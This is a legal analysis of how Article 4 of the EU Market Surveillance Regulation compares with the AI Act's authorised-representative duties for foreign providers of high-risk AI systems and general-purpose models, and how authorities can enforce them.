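# Article 4 of the EU Market Surveillance Regulation as a Precedent for Reaching Foreign AI Providers

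## What Article 4 requires of goods made outside the Union

Article 4 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allows certain goods to go on sale in the European Union only if a person or firm based in the Union answers for them to the authorities. It has applied since 16 July 2021 and covers product groups including toys, electrical equipment and machinery. The Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), is the EU's general law on checking that products on its market comply with product rules.

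The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies outside the Union that supply high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, to appoint an authorised representative inside it (Article 22). The same applies to foreign suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many other systems (Article 54). The related rule for goods is older and more detailed.

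Article 4 addresses the difficulty of enforcing product rules against makers outside the Union. Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, buys a toy online and finds that a small magnet comes loose in a child's mouth. The maker is in Shenzhen. The authority can write to the maker, but it has no power to inspect the factory, and the maker may ignore a recall order. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which set out the case for a new law, reported that authorities had great difficulty tracing non-compliant imports bought online and finding anyone responsible within their jurisdiction.

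Online selling made the problem worse by removing the importer from the supply chain. A toy made outside the Union and sold in a Lyon shop normally has an importer, which EU law defines as a person or firm based in the Union that places a product from a third country on the Union market. Product laws already gave importers most of the duties that Article 4 now contains.

### The condition, and who can meet it

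Under Article 4(1), a product on the Article's list may be placed on the market only if an operator based in the Union is responsible for a set of tasks relating to it. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product on the Union market in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. The condition applies regardless of the product's safety, so even a safe toy cannot lawfully be sold without such an operator.

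Article 4(2) lists the four kinds of operator that can fill the role (the "responsible operator", for short):

- a manufacturer based in the Union;
- an importer, where the manufacturer is based elsewhere;
- an authorised representative, meaning a person or firm in the Union that holds a written mandate from the manufacturer to perform the tasks;
- a fulfilment service provider based in the Union, if none of the others exists.

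A fulfilment service provider is a firm that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own. Postal, parcel and freight carriers do not count.

The text clearly places the fulfilment firm last, but it does not rank an importer against a representative. The European Commission's *Guidelines for economic operators and market surveillance authorities* (2021), which are not binding, give the role to the representative if the manufacturer has mandated one for the Article 4 tasks, even where the manufacturer is itself in the Union or an importer exists. Without a mandate, who has the role depends on the supply chain.

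"Manufacturer" also includes anyone who has a product designed or made by others and markets it under their own name or trademark. If a Danish company sells a Chinese-made toy under its own brand, the toy's manufacturer is therefore the Danish company, not the Chinese maker.

### The four tasks

Under Article 4(3)(a), the responsible operator must verify, before any authority asks, that the manufacturer has drawn up a declaration of conformity and technical documentation. The declaration is a signed statement that the product meets the applicable EU rules, and the technical documentation is the file of designs, tests and assessments that supports it. (Construction products have a declaration of performance instead.) The operator must keep the declaration, generally for ten years after the product goes on the market, but need not hold the technical file. According to the European Commission,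 the operator only has to check that the file exists and obtain the manufacturer's assurance that the manufacturer will provide it on request, either to the operator or directly to the authority.

Second, if an authority makes a reasoned request, the operator must provide all the information and documents needed to show that the product conforms, in a language the authority can easily understand. The operator and the authority can agree on the language, which need not be the national one.

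The third duty is to warn the market surveillance authorities, without waiting for a request, when the operator has reason to believe that a product presents a risk. The Commission reads this to mean the authorities of every Member State where the product has been on sale.

The last task, cooperation, is the most demanding. It includes making sure that somebody takes immediate corrective action when the product does not comply with the rules, or reduces the risk if a full remedy is impossible. The action might be a change to the design, a withdrawal (stopping goods still in the supply chain) or a recall (getting goods back from buyers). The operator must see to this when an authority requires it, and on its own initiative if it has reason to think the product presents a risk.

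The European Commission reads "making sure" to mean that the operator does not have to fix or recall anything itself, unless the law for that type of product separately obliges it to. The operator may ask the manufacturer to act and then check that the manufacturer has done so. An importer of toys usually has its own duties to fix or recall products, but a representative or a warehouse firm may have none, and its usefulness to the authority then depends on whether the manufacturer responds to it.

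If the manufacturer does not answer, the Commission advises the operator to remind it of its obligations and, if that fails, to leave the role. An importer would stop placing the product on the market, a representative could try to end the relationship, and a fulfilment firm would stop dispatching the product. These steps block future sales but do little about the toys already in people's homes. For those toys, the authority may be in nearly the same position as before, although it can penalise an operator that neglects its tasks. The manufacturer remains responsible throughout for the product's compliance.

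### Names, mandates and the closed list

Authorities need to be able to find the responsible operator, so Article 4(4) requires its name and contact details, including a postal address, to appear on the product, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document. A web address may be added but cannot replace the postal address. The European Commission explains that an entry in the electronic customs declaration is not enough, because the declaration does not physically travel with the goods. The details must accompany the goods when they reach customs, so a foreign seller has to provide them before shipping.

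Article 5 adds rules for the authorised representative. The mandate must cover all the tasks in Article 4(3), and the representative must give an authority a copy of the mandate on request, in an EU language the authority chooses. Representatives must also have "the appropriate means" to fulfil their tasks. The Regulation does not define this phrase or set a minimum for staff, technical knowledge, capital or insurance. A one-person office with a good filing system might meet the standard for a simple toy, but it is much less clear whether it would for industrial machinery.

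Article 4 applies only to products covered by a law that Article 4(5) lists or by another law that explicitly refers to Article 4, which is how drones came under it. The list had eighteen laws when the Regulation passed in 2019 and grew to twenty when legislators added batteries in 2023 and critical raw materials in 2024. It includes laws on toys, radio equipment, gas appliances, protective equipment, construction products, pressure equipment, fireworks and pleasure boats. Other products are outside Article 4, however dangerous they are.

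### A toy from Shenzhen

For example, a company in Shenzhen makes a plastic toy with a magnet inside and sells it under its own brand.

In the first version, a wholesaler in Rotterdam buys five thousand of the toys and supplies shops in the Netherlands and Belgium. As the importer, the wholesaler is the responsible operator, and its name goes on the goods. If a second wholesaler in Warsaw brings in the same toy, each is responsible for the units it imports. A Dutch inspector who finds the loose magnet can deal with a company in the Netherlands.

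If the manufacturer signs a mandate with a compliance firm in Dublin, the firm becomes the responsible operator for the toy, including the wholesalers' stock, although the wholesalers keep their separate duties under toy law. A representative appointed under the older toy rules typically holds documents, answers requests and cooperates when an authority asks. Those rules did not generally require a mandate to cover warnings about risk. A manufacturer that relies on such a mandate must extend it to cover them, or the Dublin firm will not be a representative under Article 4.

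Suppose instead that there is no importer and no mandate. The maker sells through an online marketplace and keeps its stock in a warehouse near Leipzig, where a logistics firm packs and dispatches each order. That firm is the responsible operator by default. It did not design, buy or choose the toy, and its client may be its only contact with the factory. The European Commission therefore advises such firms to refuse goods unless they first obtain the declaration of conformity and a promise of cooperation. The marketplace has no specific duty under Article 4 if it only hosts the offer. If it also runs the warehouse, as some do, it can become the responsible operator.

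In the last version, a parent in Lyon orders the toy from the maker's website, and it arrives by post from China. No warehouse firm is involved, and the postal carriers do not count as responsible operators. The parent is not an importer, because buying a toy for one's own child is not supplying it in the course of business. Unless the maker has appointed a representative, nobody in the Union is responsible for the toy, and the sale is unlawful.

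A seller can breach Article 4 before shipping anything, because Article 6 treats a product offered online as already made available on the market if the offer targets end users in the Union. An offer does so when the seller directs its activities to a Member State "by any means". This is assessed case by case, and the European Commission mentions where the seller will ship, which languages the site uses and how customers can pay. A French-language page offering delivery to Lyon would very likely meet the test. A site in Chinese that ships only within China falls outside it, even though people in Lyon can open the page. A maker without a representative in the Union may not offer a product covered by Article 4 to buyers there. A marketplace that receives a sufficiently precise notice about such a listing must act quickly to remove it or block access, or it loses its usual protection from liability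 for what others post.

Article 4's effect depends on how goods reach the buyer. When there is an importer, it mostly repeats earlier duties. When goods ship from a warehouse in the Union, it creates a responsible party where product law had none. When a parcel comes directly from a foreign seller with no responsible party in the Union, the sale is illegal, but authorities still face nearly the same problem the law was meant to solve. Enforcement then depends heavily on whether customs officers notice that the responsible party's name is missing.

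### Where the device came from

The role of authorised representative predates Article 4. Decision No 768/2008/EC of the Parliament and Council set out model provisions for later product laws, with standard duties for manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. These provisions made appointing a representative optional for manufacturers, and many product laws followed them.

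EU law had already made a representative in the Union compulsory for foreign makers of medical devices and marine equipment, and cosmetics law required a "responsible person". The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, extended the idea beyond goods. Many companies outside the Union that offer services to people in it, or monitor their behaviour there, must appoint a representative even though they send no goods through customs.

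In December 2017, the European Commission proposed extending the requirement to nearly all products under harmonised EU rules. Its draft excluded products under the energy-labelling rules. It also excluded cosmetics and medical devices, because the Commission considered that their own laws achieved the same result. The draft called the new figure a "person responsible for compliance information", an accurate name for someone who would keep documents, supply information and cooperate on request. The recitals describe this person as someone to whom authorities can address questions.

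Parliament and Council cut the scope to a closed list, leaving out lifts, cableway installations and civil explosives, which the proposal had covered. But they also added duties to warn of risks and ensure corrective action, and they added fulfilment firms to the persons responsible, which the Commission had not proposed. Even so, in 2021 the Commission described the aim as mainly to make checks on compliance documents easier, and noted that Article 4 gives consumers no new rights against the responsible operator.

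### Territorial extension

Critics complain that Europe is using rules like this one to legislate for the rest of the world. Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, draws a distinction that helps to judge how far this is true. A law is extraterritorial if it imposes duties on people who have no relevant connection with the regulator's territory. Scott uses "territorial extension" for a law that is triggered by something within the territory but requires the regulator to consider conduct abroad when applying it.

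Aviation is a clear example, which *The Territorial Reach of EU Law* (Marzal, 2024) discusses alongside similar cases on animal transport and cosmetics. The EU applied its emissions trading scheme to flights landing at or leaving from its airports, and counted their emissions outside European airspace too. Airlines objected that this was extraterritorial. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that the aircraft were physically in a Member State and so under its full jurisdiction.

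Article 4 is an example of territorial extension. It applies when a product is supplied on the Union market, and the person responsible for its tasks is in the Union. However, the authority largely examines what happened abroad, such as how a factory in Shenzhen designed a toy, which tests it ran and what it wrote in the technical file. Corrective action may also have to happen there. The extension concerns which facts are legally relevant and what pressure the market can exert, but it gives a Dutch inspector no new power to enforce an order in China.

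Ryngaert (2014) argues in *Whither Territoriality* that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it sets conditions for foreign goods and services, while the effects reach well beyond its borders. This argument has some force for a manufacturer that depends on European customers, since a condition of sale can feel much like an order. But the manufacturer can still choose not to sell in the EU, and Article 4 does not require a responsible operator in the Union for a toy made for Brazil.

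Article 6 is less clearly territorial. The seller, the website and the stock may all be abroad when the breach occurs, and the link with the Union is that the offer targets buyers there. Scott (2014), in *The new EU 'extraterritoriality'*, found that some EU legislation, notably in financial regulation, applies to conduct abroad through triggers that are neither plainly territorial nor plainly extraterritorial. Targeting resembles these triggers, although it still requires a prospective buyer in the Union.

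EU data protection law at the time of *Google Spain*, which Marzal also examines, applied to processing carried out in the context of the activities of an establishment in a Member State. The Court held that the law covered the search engine run by Google's American parent company, because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable. Google had chosen to open an office in Spain for commercial reasons. Article 4 goes further by requiring a manufacturer with no such office to find someone in the Union before it can sell there.

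## How the AI Act's authorised representative compares with Article 4

### Whether Article 4 itself covers AI

Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. *Article 74*, the European Commission's online text with the July 2026 amendments, provides that "product" in the Regulation includes every AI system within the Act's scope. Taken alone, this seems to bring AI under Article 4 too, so a foreign maker of recruitment software would need a responsible operator in the Union, as a toy maker does.

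Article 4 almost certainly does not apply to an AI system just because the AI Act covers it. Article 4 applies only to products subject to a law that is on the closed list in Article 4(5) or that explicitly refers to Article 4. The AI Act is not on the list, and its Article 74(1) refers only to the Regulation as a whole. Reading "AI system" for "product" makes no difference, because Article 4 would then apply only to AI systems subject to one of the listed laws, and ordinary recruitment software is not. The European Commission stated the rule in March 2021, a month before it proposed the AI Act, so it was not ruling on AI in particular.

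Other parts of the Regulation support the same reading. The Regulation gives way to more specific rules with the same objective, and Article 4 does not cover sectors whose own laws already achieve its result. Article 22 of the AI Act is such a rule. General-purpose AI models are even further from Article 4's scope, since Article 74(1) of the AI Act mentions only AI systems.

A physical product that contains AI can fall under both regimes. Suppose the company in Shenzhen makes a ride-on toy with an AI system that brakes before a collision. Article 4 covers toys, and the braking system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component and toy law requires a third party to assess the toy. A wholesaler in Rotterdam that imports the toy would then satisfy Article 4 but not Article 22 of the AI Act, so the company would also have to appoint a representative. The company could give one firm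 in Dublin both mandates.

This overlap is shrinking. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where Article 22 does not apply. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into machinery law, but it does not have to carry over Article 22. A foreign maker of an AI-controlled industrial machine will therefore need a responsible operator under Article 4 but no representative under the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws give equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 22 for the products those laws cover.

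### The mandate and its tasks

The AI Act places the duty to appoint an authorised representative on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 22* requires a provider established outside the Union to appoint a representative by written mandate before making a high-risk system available on the Union market. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the parallel rule for general-purpose models, which applies before a provider places a model on the market.

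Both articles oblige the provider to enable the representative to do its work, whereas the Market Surveillance Regulation requires the representative itself to have "the appropriate means". Neither article sets a minimum level of technical knowledge. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says in *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) that a letter of appointment is enough and that the provider may appoint its own subsidiary in the Union.

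The representative for a high-risk system must verify that the provider has drawn up the declaration of conformity and the technical documentation, much as under Article 4. It must also verify that the provider has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The representative for a general-purpose model has a much harder job. It must verify that the provider has fulfilled all its obligations under Article 53. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it must also verify compliance with Article 55. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that these obligations include evaluating the model and testing it against deliberate attacks, and that checking them can require access to a wide range of internal documents. A compliance firm can confirm that a toy's test report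 exists, but few such firms are likely to have the expertise to confirm that an AI laboratory has properly assessed the risks of its newest model.

Both kinds of representative under the AI Act must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system or model goes on the market. Article 4 requires only that the file exists and that the manufacturer has promised to provide it. The AI Act's rule is better for an authority, because the file is already in the Union if the provider stops answering.

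When an authority makes a reasoned request, the representative must provide all the information needed to show compliance. For high-risk systems this includes access to logs, the records of events that a system generates automatically, but only "to the extent such logs are under the control of the provider". A provider that runs the system on its own servers will normally have the logs, but if the customer runs it, the representative may have no logs to provide.

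Article 4 is stricter about dangerous products because it requires the responsible operator to warn of risks without being asked and to ensure corrective action. An AI representative must cooperate when an authority acts to reduce a risk, but only on a reasoned request, and neither of the AI Act's articles on representatives requires it to ensure that problems are corrected.

The AI Act has a different safeguard, which requires the representative to end the mandate if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act, and to tell the authority why immediately. The text sets no threshold, so even a minor breach seems to count. The authority gets a warning but loses its contact in the Union at the same time. The safeguard also relies on a firm to report and drop a paying client, or on a subsidiary to report its parent.

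| | Article 4: listed goods | Article 22: high-risk AI systems | Article 54: general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone places a listed product on the Union market | A non-EU provider makes a system available on the Union market | A non-EU provider places a model on the Union market, unless the model is open-source and without systemic risk |
| Who qualifies | EU manufacturer, importer, authorised representative or fulfilment service provider | Authorised representative only | Authorised representative only |
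| Tasks | Check that documents exist; keep the declaration; supply information; warn of risks; make sure of corrective action | Check documents and conformity assessment; keep the file for ten years; supply information and logs; cooperate; handle or check registration; end the mandate and report if the provider breaks the law | Check the documentation and all the provider's obligations; keep the file for ten years; supply information; cooperate; end the mandate and report if the provider breaks the law |
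| Answers to | National market surveillance authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and national authorities |
| Fallback if the maker appoints nobody | The importer or, failing that, the fulfilment service provider | None | None |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since the 2026 amendments, it has also had sole charge of many AI systems that companies build on their own models. If an American developer sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, its representative would answer to the AI Office rather than to a Danish or German authority.

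Stephenson Harwood describes the representative as stepping into the position of the provider, a description that goes further than the list of tasks. The mandate must allow authorities to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider", but the representative does not have to redesign a system or retrain a model, and in most cases it could not.

### From fallback to fixed requirement

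The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was closer to Article 4 than the final Act is. It required a foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative only where no importer could be identified, and it had no equivalent of Article 54. The final Act requires a representative whether or not an importer can be identified. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, the purpose is to ensure that a person in the Union can inform the authorities about compliance "under all circumstances", since suppliers make digital products available in different ways.

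Unlike Article 4, the AI Act does not let an importer take the representative's place, which suits software. It is usually clear who imported a container of toys, but when a customer opens a foreign website and starts using a program, it can be hard to say whether anybody imported anything. A provider should not be able to avoid appointing a representative by pointing to a reseller who may or may not qualify as an importer. Article 23 still requires importers to make sure that the provider of a high-risk system has appointed a representative, to keep certain documents and to cooperate with authorities.

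### When the duties apply

Article 54 has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Article 22 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to recruitment tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed this to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, there is therefore no practical experience of compulsory representatives for high-risk AI.

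Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit is lawfully on the market before the rules begin to apply, later units of the same type and design receive the same treatment.

### Recruitment software used through a browser

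A company in Austin, Texas, sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer in Copenhagen subscribes to it and uses it through a browser. From 2 December 2027, the company must have a representative in the Union before it makes such a tool available there. The representative's name and contact details must appear in the instructions for use, the declaration of conformity and the registration. Because nothing passes through customs, no customs officer can notice if these details are missing.

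If the company signed its first customer in the Union in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged tool without a representative. Software companies update their products often, so how long it could do this will depend largely on which updates count as significant changes in design.

Suppose the company has no grace period and ignores Article 22. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, defines an importer as a person in the Union who places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone from a third country. A Danish reseller could meet this definition. If the employer buys directly from Austin, there is no importer, because the employer uses the tool and does not supply it to anyone. Neither the cloud company that hosts the software nor an app store that listed it would become responsible. With goods, the logistics firm near Leipzig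 would have been responsible by default.

One reason to leave hosts out is that a cloud company may not know what its customers are running, while a warehouse firm can see which goods it handles. But unlike Article 4, Article 22 cannot supply a responsible party when the maker has done nothing.

The case for requiring a representative is weaker still if the software stays in Texas. Suppose the Danish employer sends its applications to a recruitment agency in Austin, which runs the tool there and returns a shortlist. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) when the system's output is used in the Union. The Act therefore covers both the tool's maker and the agency. But Article 22 applies only when a provider makes a system available on the Union market. It is not clear that the maker has done this, so it may not have to appoint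 a representative.

A recital cannot create a duty that the article does not contain, though a court could read Article 22 more broadly in light of recital 82. The targeting rule in Article 6 of the Market Surveillance Regulation would not help much either, because nobody is offering the tool to users in Denmark. The 2026 amendments left Article 2(1)(c) unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

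### An open-weight model from China

A laboratory in Hangzhou releases an open-weight model, publishing the weights (the numerical values the model learned in training) so that anyone can download and run it. The laboratory uploads the model to a model hub, a website that hosts models. A start-up in Berlin downloads the model and uses it to build a customer-service assistant.

If the model does not pose systemic risk, the laboratory probably needs no representative. Article 54(6) exempts models released under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute them, provided that the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. A licence that banned commercial use would probably not qualify. The exemption spares developers who earn nothing from a model the cost of a representative, and authorities can examine the model themselves.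 The laboratory must still have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data, but nobody in the Union has to answer for either, since the start-up is responsible only for its assistant.

The exemption covers models but not high-risk systems. If the laboratory released an open-source recruitment tool on the Union market, it would still need a representative under Article 22.

The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, so the laboratory must then appoint a representative before placing the model on the Union market, even though it gives the weights away. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models as posing it. If the laboratory appoints no one, the hub does not take over the role. The start-up has no duty to check, because Article 23 concerns only importers of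 high-risk systems. But it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to firms that build on a model and believe its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55.

The laboratory might instead exclude the Union in its licence. The Commission's non-binding July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat a firm as a model's provider if it builds the model into a system that it supplies in the Union and the model's maker has clearly excluded that market. The Berlin start-up would then have to meet the provider's obligations itself, and since it is in the Union, it would need no representative.

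This is the closest the AI rules come to the fulfilment firm's default role, but the burden is much heavier because the start-up would have to document a model it did not train. The start-up would also be worse off if the laboratory openly stayed out of the Union than if it supplied the Union and ignored Article 54.

### Product-safety law as a template for AI

Besides the authorised representative, the AI Act took declarations of conformity, technical files and market surveillance from product law. Some scholars doubt that these suit its aims. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, as summarised in Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025), argue that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on the much more limited template of product-safety legislation. In their view, countries that copy the Act will spread an approach that fails to protect those rights and may even help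 to undermine them.

Both the Market Surveillance Regulation and the AI Act define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. An inspector can apply this definition to a loose magnet in a toy by testing how easily it comes out and asking a doctor what happens when a child swallows it. The definition is harder to apply to a hiring tool that ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. Each applicant sees only one rejection, the unfairness appears only across many decisions, and there is no agreed scale for its severity. An authorised representative does not solve this problem, because it verifies only that the provider carried out an assessment, and the assessment may have measured the wrong things.

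Crum himself expects regulators in different countries to learn from one another and copy selectively, with the EU as one participant among several, and he finds the Act procedural and open-ended. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* likewise reports that the Act is having little influence abroad. If that continues, there is less reason to worry about exporting a flawed model, but the objection to using it inside the Union still stands. Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* is more conditional, warning that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if the design ignores the structural differences between the two traditions, while leaving room for implementation and later laws to address this.

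The Act adapts the template in Article 22, which requires the representative to keep its documents available to national bodies that supervise other relevant EU law, as well as to market surveillance authorities. A data protection authority looking into the Copenhagen employer's tool could therefore ask for the file. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The file is a starting point, but much of it will be the provider's own account of its system.

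## What authorities can do when the representative is missing or fails

If a Dutch inspector finds a loose magnet in a toy from Shenzhen, the next step depends on whether the toy has a responsible operator. If the operator is a compliance firm in Dublin, the authority asks the firm for the toy's documents. If the toy proves unsafe or breaks the rules, Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation obliges the authority to require corrective action by a set date, which can include destroying the stock.

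Article 14 sets out the minimum powers that every Member State must give its authorities. They can inspect business premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them, and demand documents wherever the operator stores them. But the power to demand documents kept abroad is useful only if the authority can put pressure on someone who can get them, and the Dublin firm may be the only such party in the Union.

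Before issuing an order, the authority must normally give the operator at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the operator afterwards. If the operator does nothing or the danger persists, the authority must ensure the toy is taken off the market and inform the public, the Commission and the other Member States. Authorities elsewhere in the Union must then presume that the toy is non-compliant, unless one of them has investigated and concluded otherwise.

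The Dublin firm is also outside the Dutch authority's territory. The Dutch authority can ask its Irish counterpart for information it cannot obtain itself, and the Irish authority has 30 days to supply it. The Dutch authority can also ask the Irish authority to enforce a measure. The Irish authority may refuse if the request lacks information or would seriously disrupt its own work.

Article 41 leaves penalties to the Member States and requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The penalty for a representative that ignores a request therefore depends on national law. Member States may also let authorities recover the cost of testing and storage from the operator.

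### Suspension at customs

When nobody in the Union is responsible for the toy, the authority's best chance is to stop it at the border. Under Article 26, customs, or another body the Member State has put in charge of import checks, must suspend the release of goods if the responsible operator's name and contact details are missing. The officer need not test the toy or suspect that it is dangerous.

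The market surveillance authority then has four working days to ask customs to maintain the suspension. If it does not, customs must release the goods once the other formalities are complete, so an overworked authority can let a shipment through by failing to reply. If the authority concludes that the toy may not be sold, customs must refuse to release it. Customs may destroy goods that endanger users, at the expense of whoever declared them for import.

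Suspending a shipment works even if the manufacturer ignores the authorities, because the manufacturer loses the goods. But customs must first inspect the parcel, and it can examine only a small share of what arrives. A firm's name on the label also does not prove that the firm agreed to act as the representative.

### High-risk AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 83* lists a missing representative for a high-risk system as a formal breach of the AI Act, alongside a missing CE marking (the maker's mark of conformity) and missing technical documentation. An authority does not have to show that the system has harmed anyone. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the authority must order the provider to end the breach and, if the breach persists, must restrict or ban the system or ensure that it is recalled or withdrawn.

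Suppose the recruitment software company in Austin has no representative when Article 22 begins to apply. The Danish authority can order it to appoint one, but must send the order to Texas because there is no representative to receive it. If the tool itself presents a risk, the authority can also require the employer to act, since the employer is in Copenhagen. If the only breach is the missing representative, the order goes to the provider.

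It is less clear whether the company could be fined for failing to appoint anyone. Friedl reads Article 99(4)(b) as allowing a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the wording fits a representative that neglects its tasks better than a provider that never appointed one. Point (b) covers the obligations of authorised representatives under Article 22. Providers' obligations fall under point (a), which refers to Article 16, and that article does not mention appointing a representative.

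Member States may be able to fill this gap, since Article 99(1) requires them to set penalties for breaches of the Act by operators in general. The company would also risk the larger fine if it ignored an authority's request to demonstrate conformity, because Article 16 does include that duty.

The representative can clearly be fined. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large firms, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A compliance firm with a turnover of EUR 2 million could therefore be fined at most EUR 60,000, which may be less than it earns from a few well-paying clients.

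Much will depend on national authorities that are still getting organised. Member States had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance under the Act. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### General-purpose AI models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

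The AI Office cannot buy a closed model's weights and examine them the way an inspector can buy a toy and take it apart. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore specifies that an evaluation may involve access to the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. All of this requires the provider's cooperation, and the procedure gives the Article 54 representative no role in it.

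The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on making the model available. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

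Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The article does not expressly mention failure to appoint a representative, but it covers infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation". This very probably includes failure to appoint, since Article 54 places that duty on the provider. The Commission can also use Article 93 to request compliance with Article 54, and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for ignoring such a request.

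A model provider's representative, however, cannot be fined under Article 101, which applies only to providers. Friedl notes that representatives may face fines, but the provision cited covers representatives appointed under Article 22, not Article 54. National authorities could hardly impose such fines themselves, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A representative that never opened the technical file would risk its contract and its reputation, but any fine under the Act would be imposed on the provider.

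### What replaces the border

Most companies use a closed model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. The model itself may never enter the Union. The simplest way to cut off supply is for the provider to refuse customers in the Union, so an order to withdraw the model works only if the provider obeys it. A downloaded model does reach computers in the Union, but no official checks the file on the way. Removing the model from its hub page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies.

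Authorities can use a power from the law on goods against AI systems. Article 14(4)(k) of the Market Surveillance Regulation lets them order the removal of content about a product from a website or app. If the operator does not comply, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. This would affect browser-based recruitment software more than a toy, because customers use the software through the site as well as shop for it there. Blocking the site would stop most of them from using the tool at all.

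The conditions for blocking a site are much stricter than those for holding goods at customs. Authorities may block a site only to eliminate a serious risk, and only if nothing else would work. A missing representative would not be enough, even though customs can hold a container of toys over a missing name. The AI Act kept the requirement for a contact in the Union but has no equally simple way to stop a product that lacks one.

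Even this power is doubtful for models themselves, because the Market Surveillance Regulation does not cover them. Article 93 applies to the provider and does not let the Commission give orders to a model hub, a cloud company or an internet provider. If a model's maker also runs a chatbot built on it, the AI Office may be able to use its powers over AI systems against the chatbot. A hub that learns of an unlawful model may also take it down to keep its protection from liability, as a marketplace would with an unlawful toy.

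Seizing a provider's assets in the Union may be a better substitute for border controls. Commission fines are enforceable throughout the Union under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If a provider does not pay, national courts can therefore order the seizure of its bank accounts, the sums European customers owe it and its shares in local subsidiaries. Courts outside the Union generally refuse to enforce another government's fines.

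Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stresses that the new powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters. The law does apply that widely, but fines may be hard to collect from some foreign providers. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries in Ireland and many paying customers in the Union. A laboratory in Hangzhou that gives its model weights away may have neither, in which case a fine would matter mainly if the laboratory later wanted to do business in the Union.

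### What the representative itself risks

In addition to any fines, a representative may have to compensate people injured by the product. The extent of this liability varies a great deal between EU laws.

Under Article 11 of the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), the representative is jointly liable for defective devices if the foreign manufacturer has not met its own obligations under the Regulation. A patient with a faulty implant can then claim the full amount from the representative without suing abroad, and the representative has to recover the money from the manufacturer.

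Data protection law is much more lenient towards representatives. In *Rondón v LexisNexis*, a 2021 English High Court case, a businessman objected to a profile of him in an American company's database and sued only the company's representative. He relied on a recital to the General Data Protection Regulation, under which the representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company breaks the rules. The judge struck out the claim. In her view, if legislators had meant to make representatives liable for their clients' breaches, they would have written this clearly into the articles.

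The decision does not bind courts in the Union, and Spain's data protection statute does the opposite: it makes representatives jointly liable with the companies they represent when someone claims compensation.

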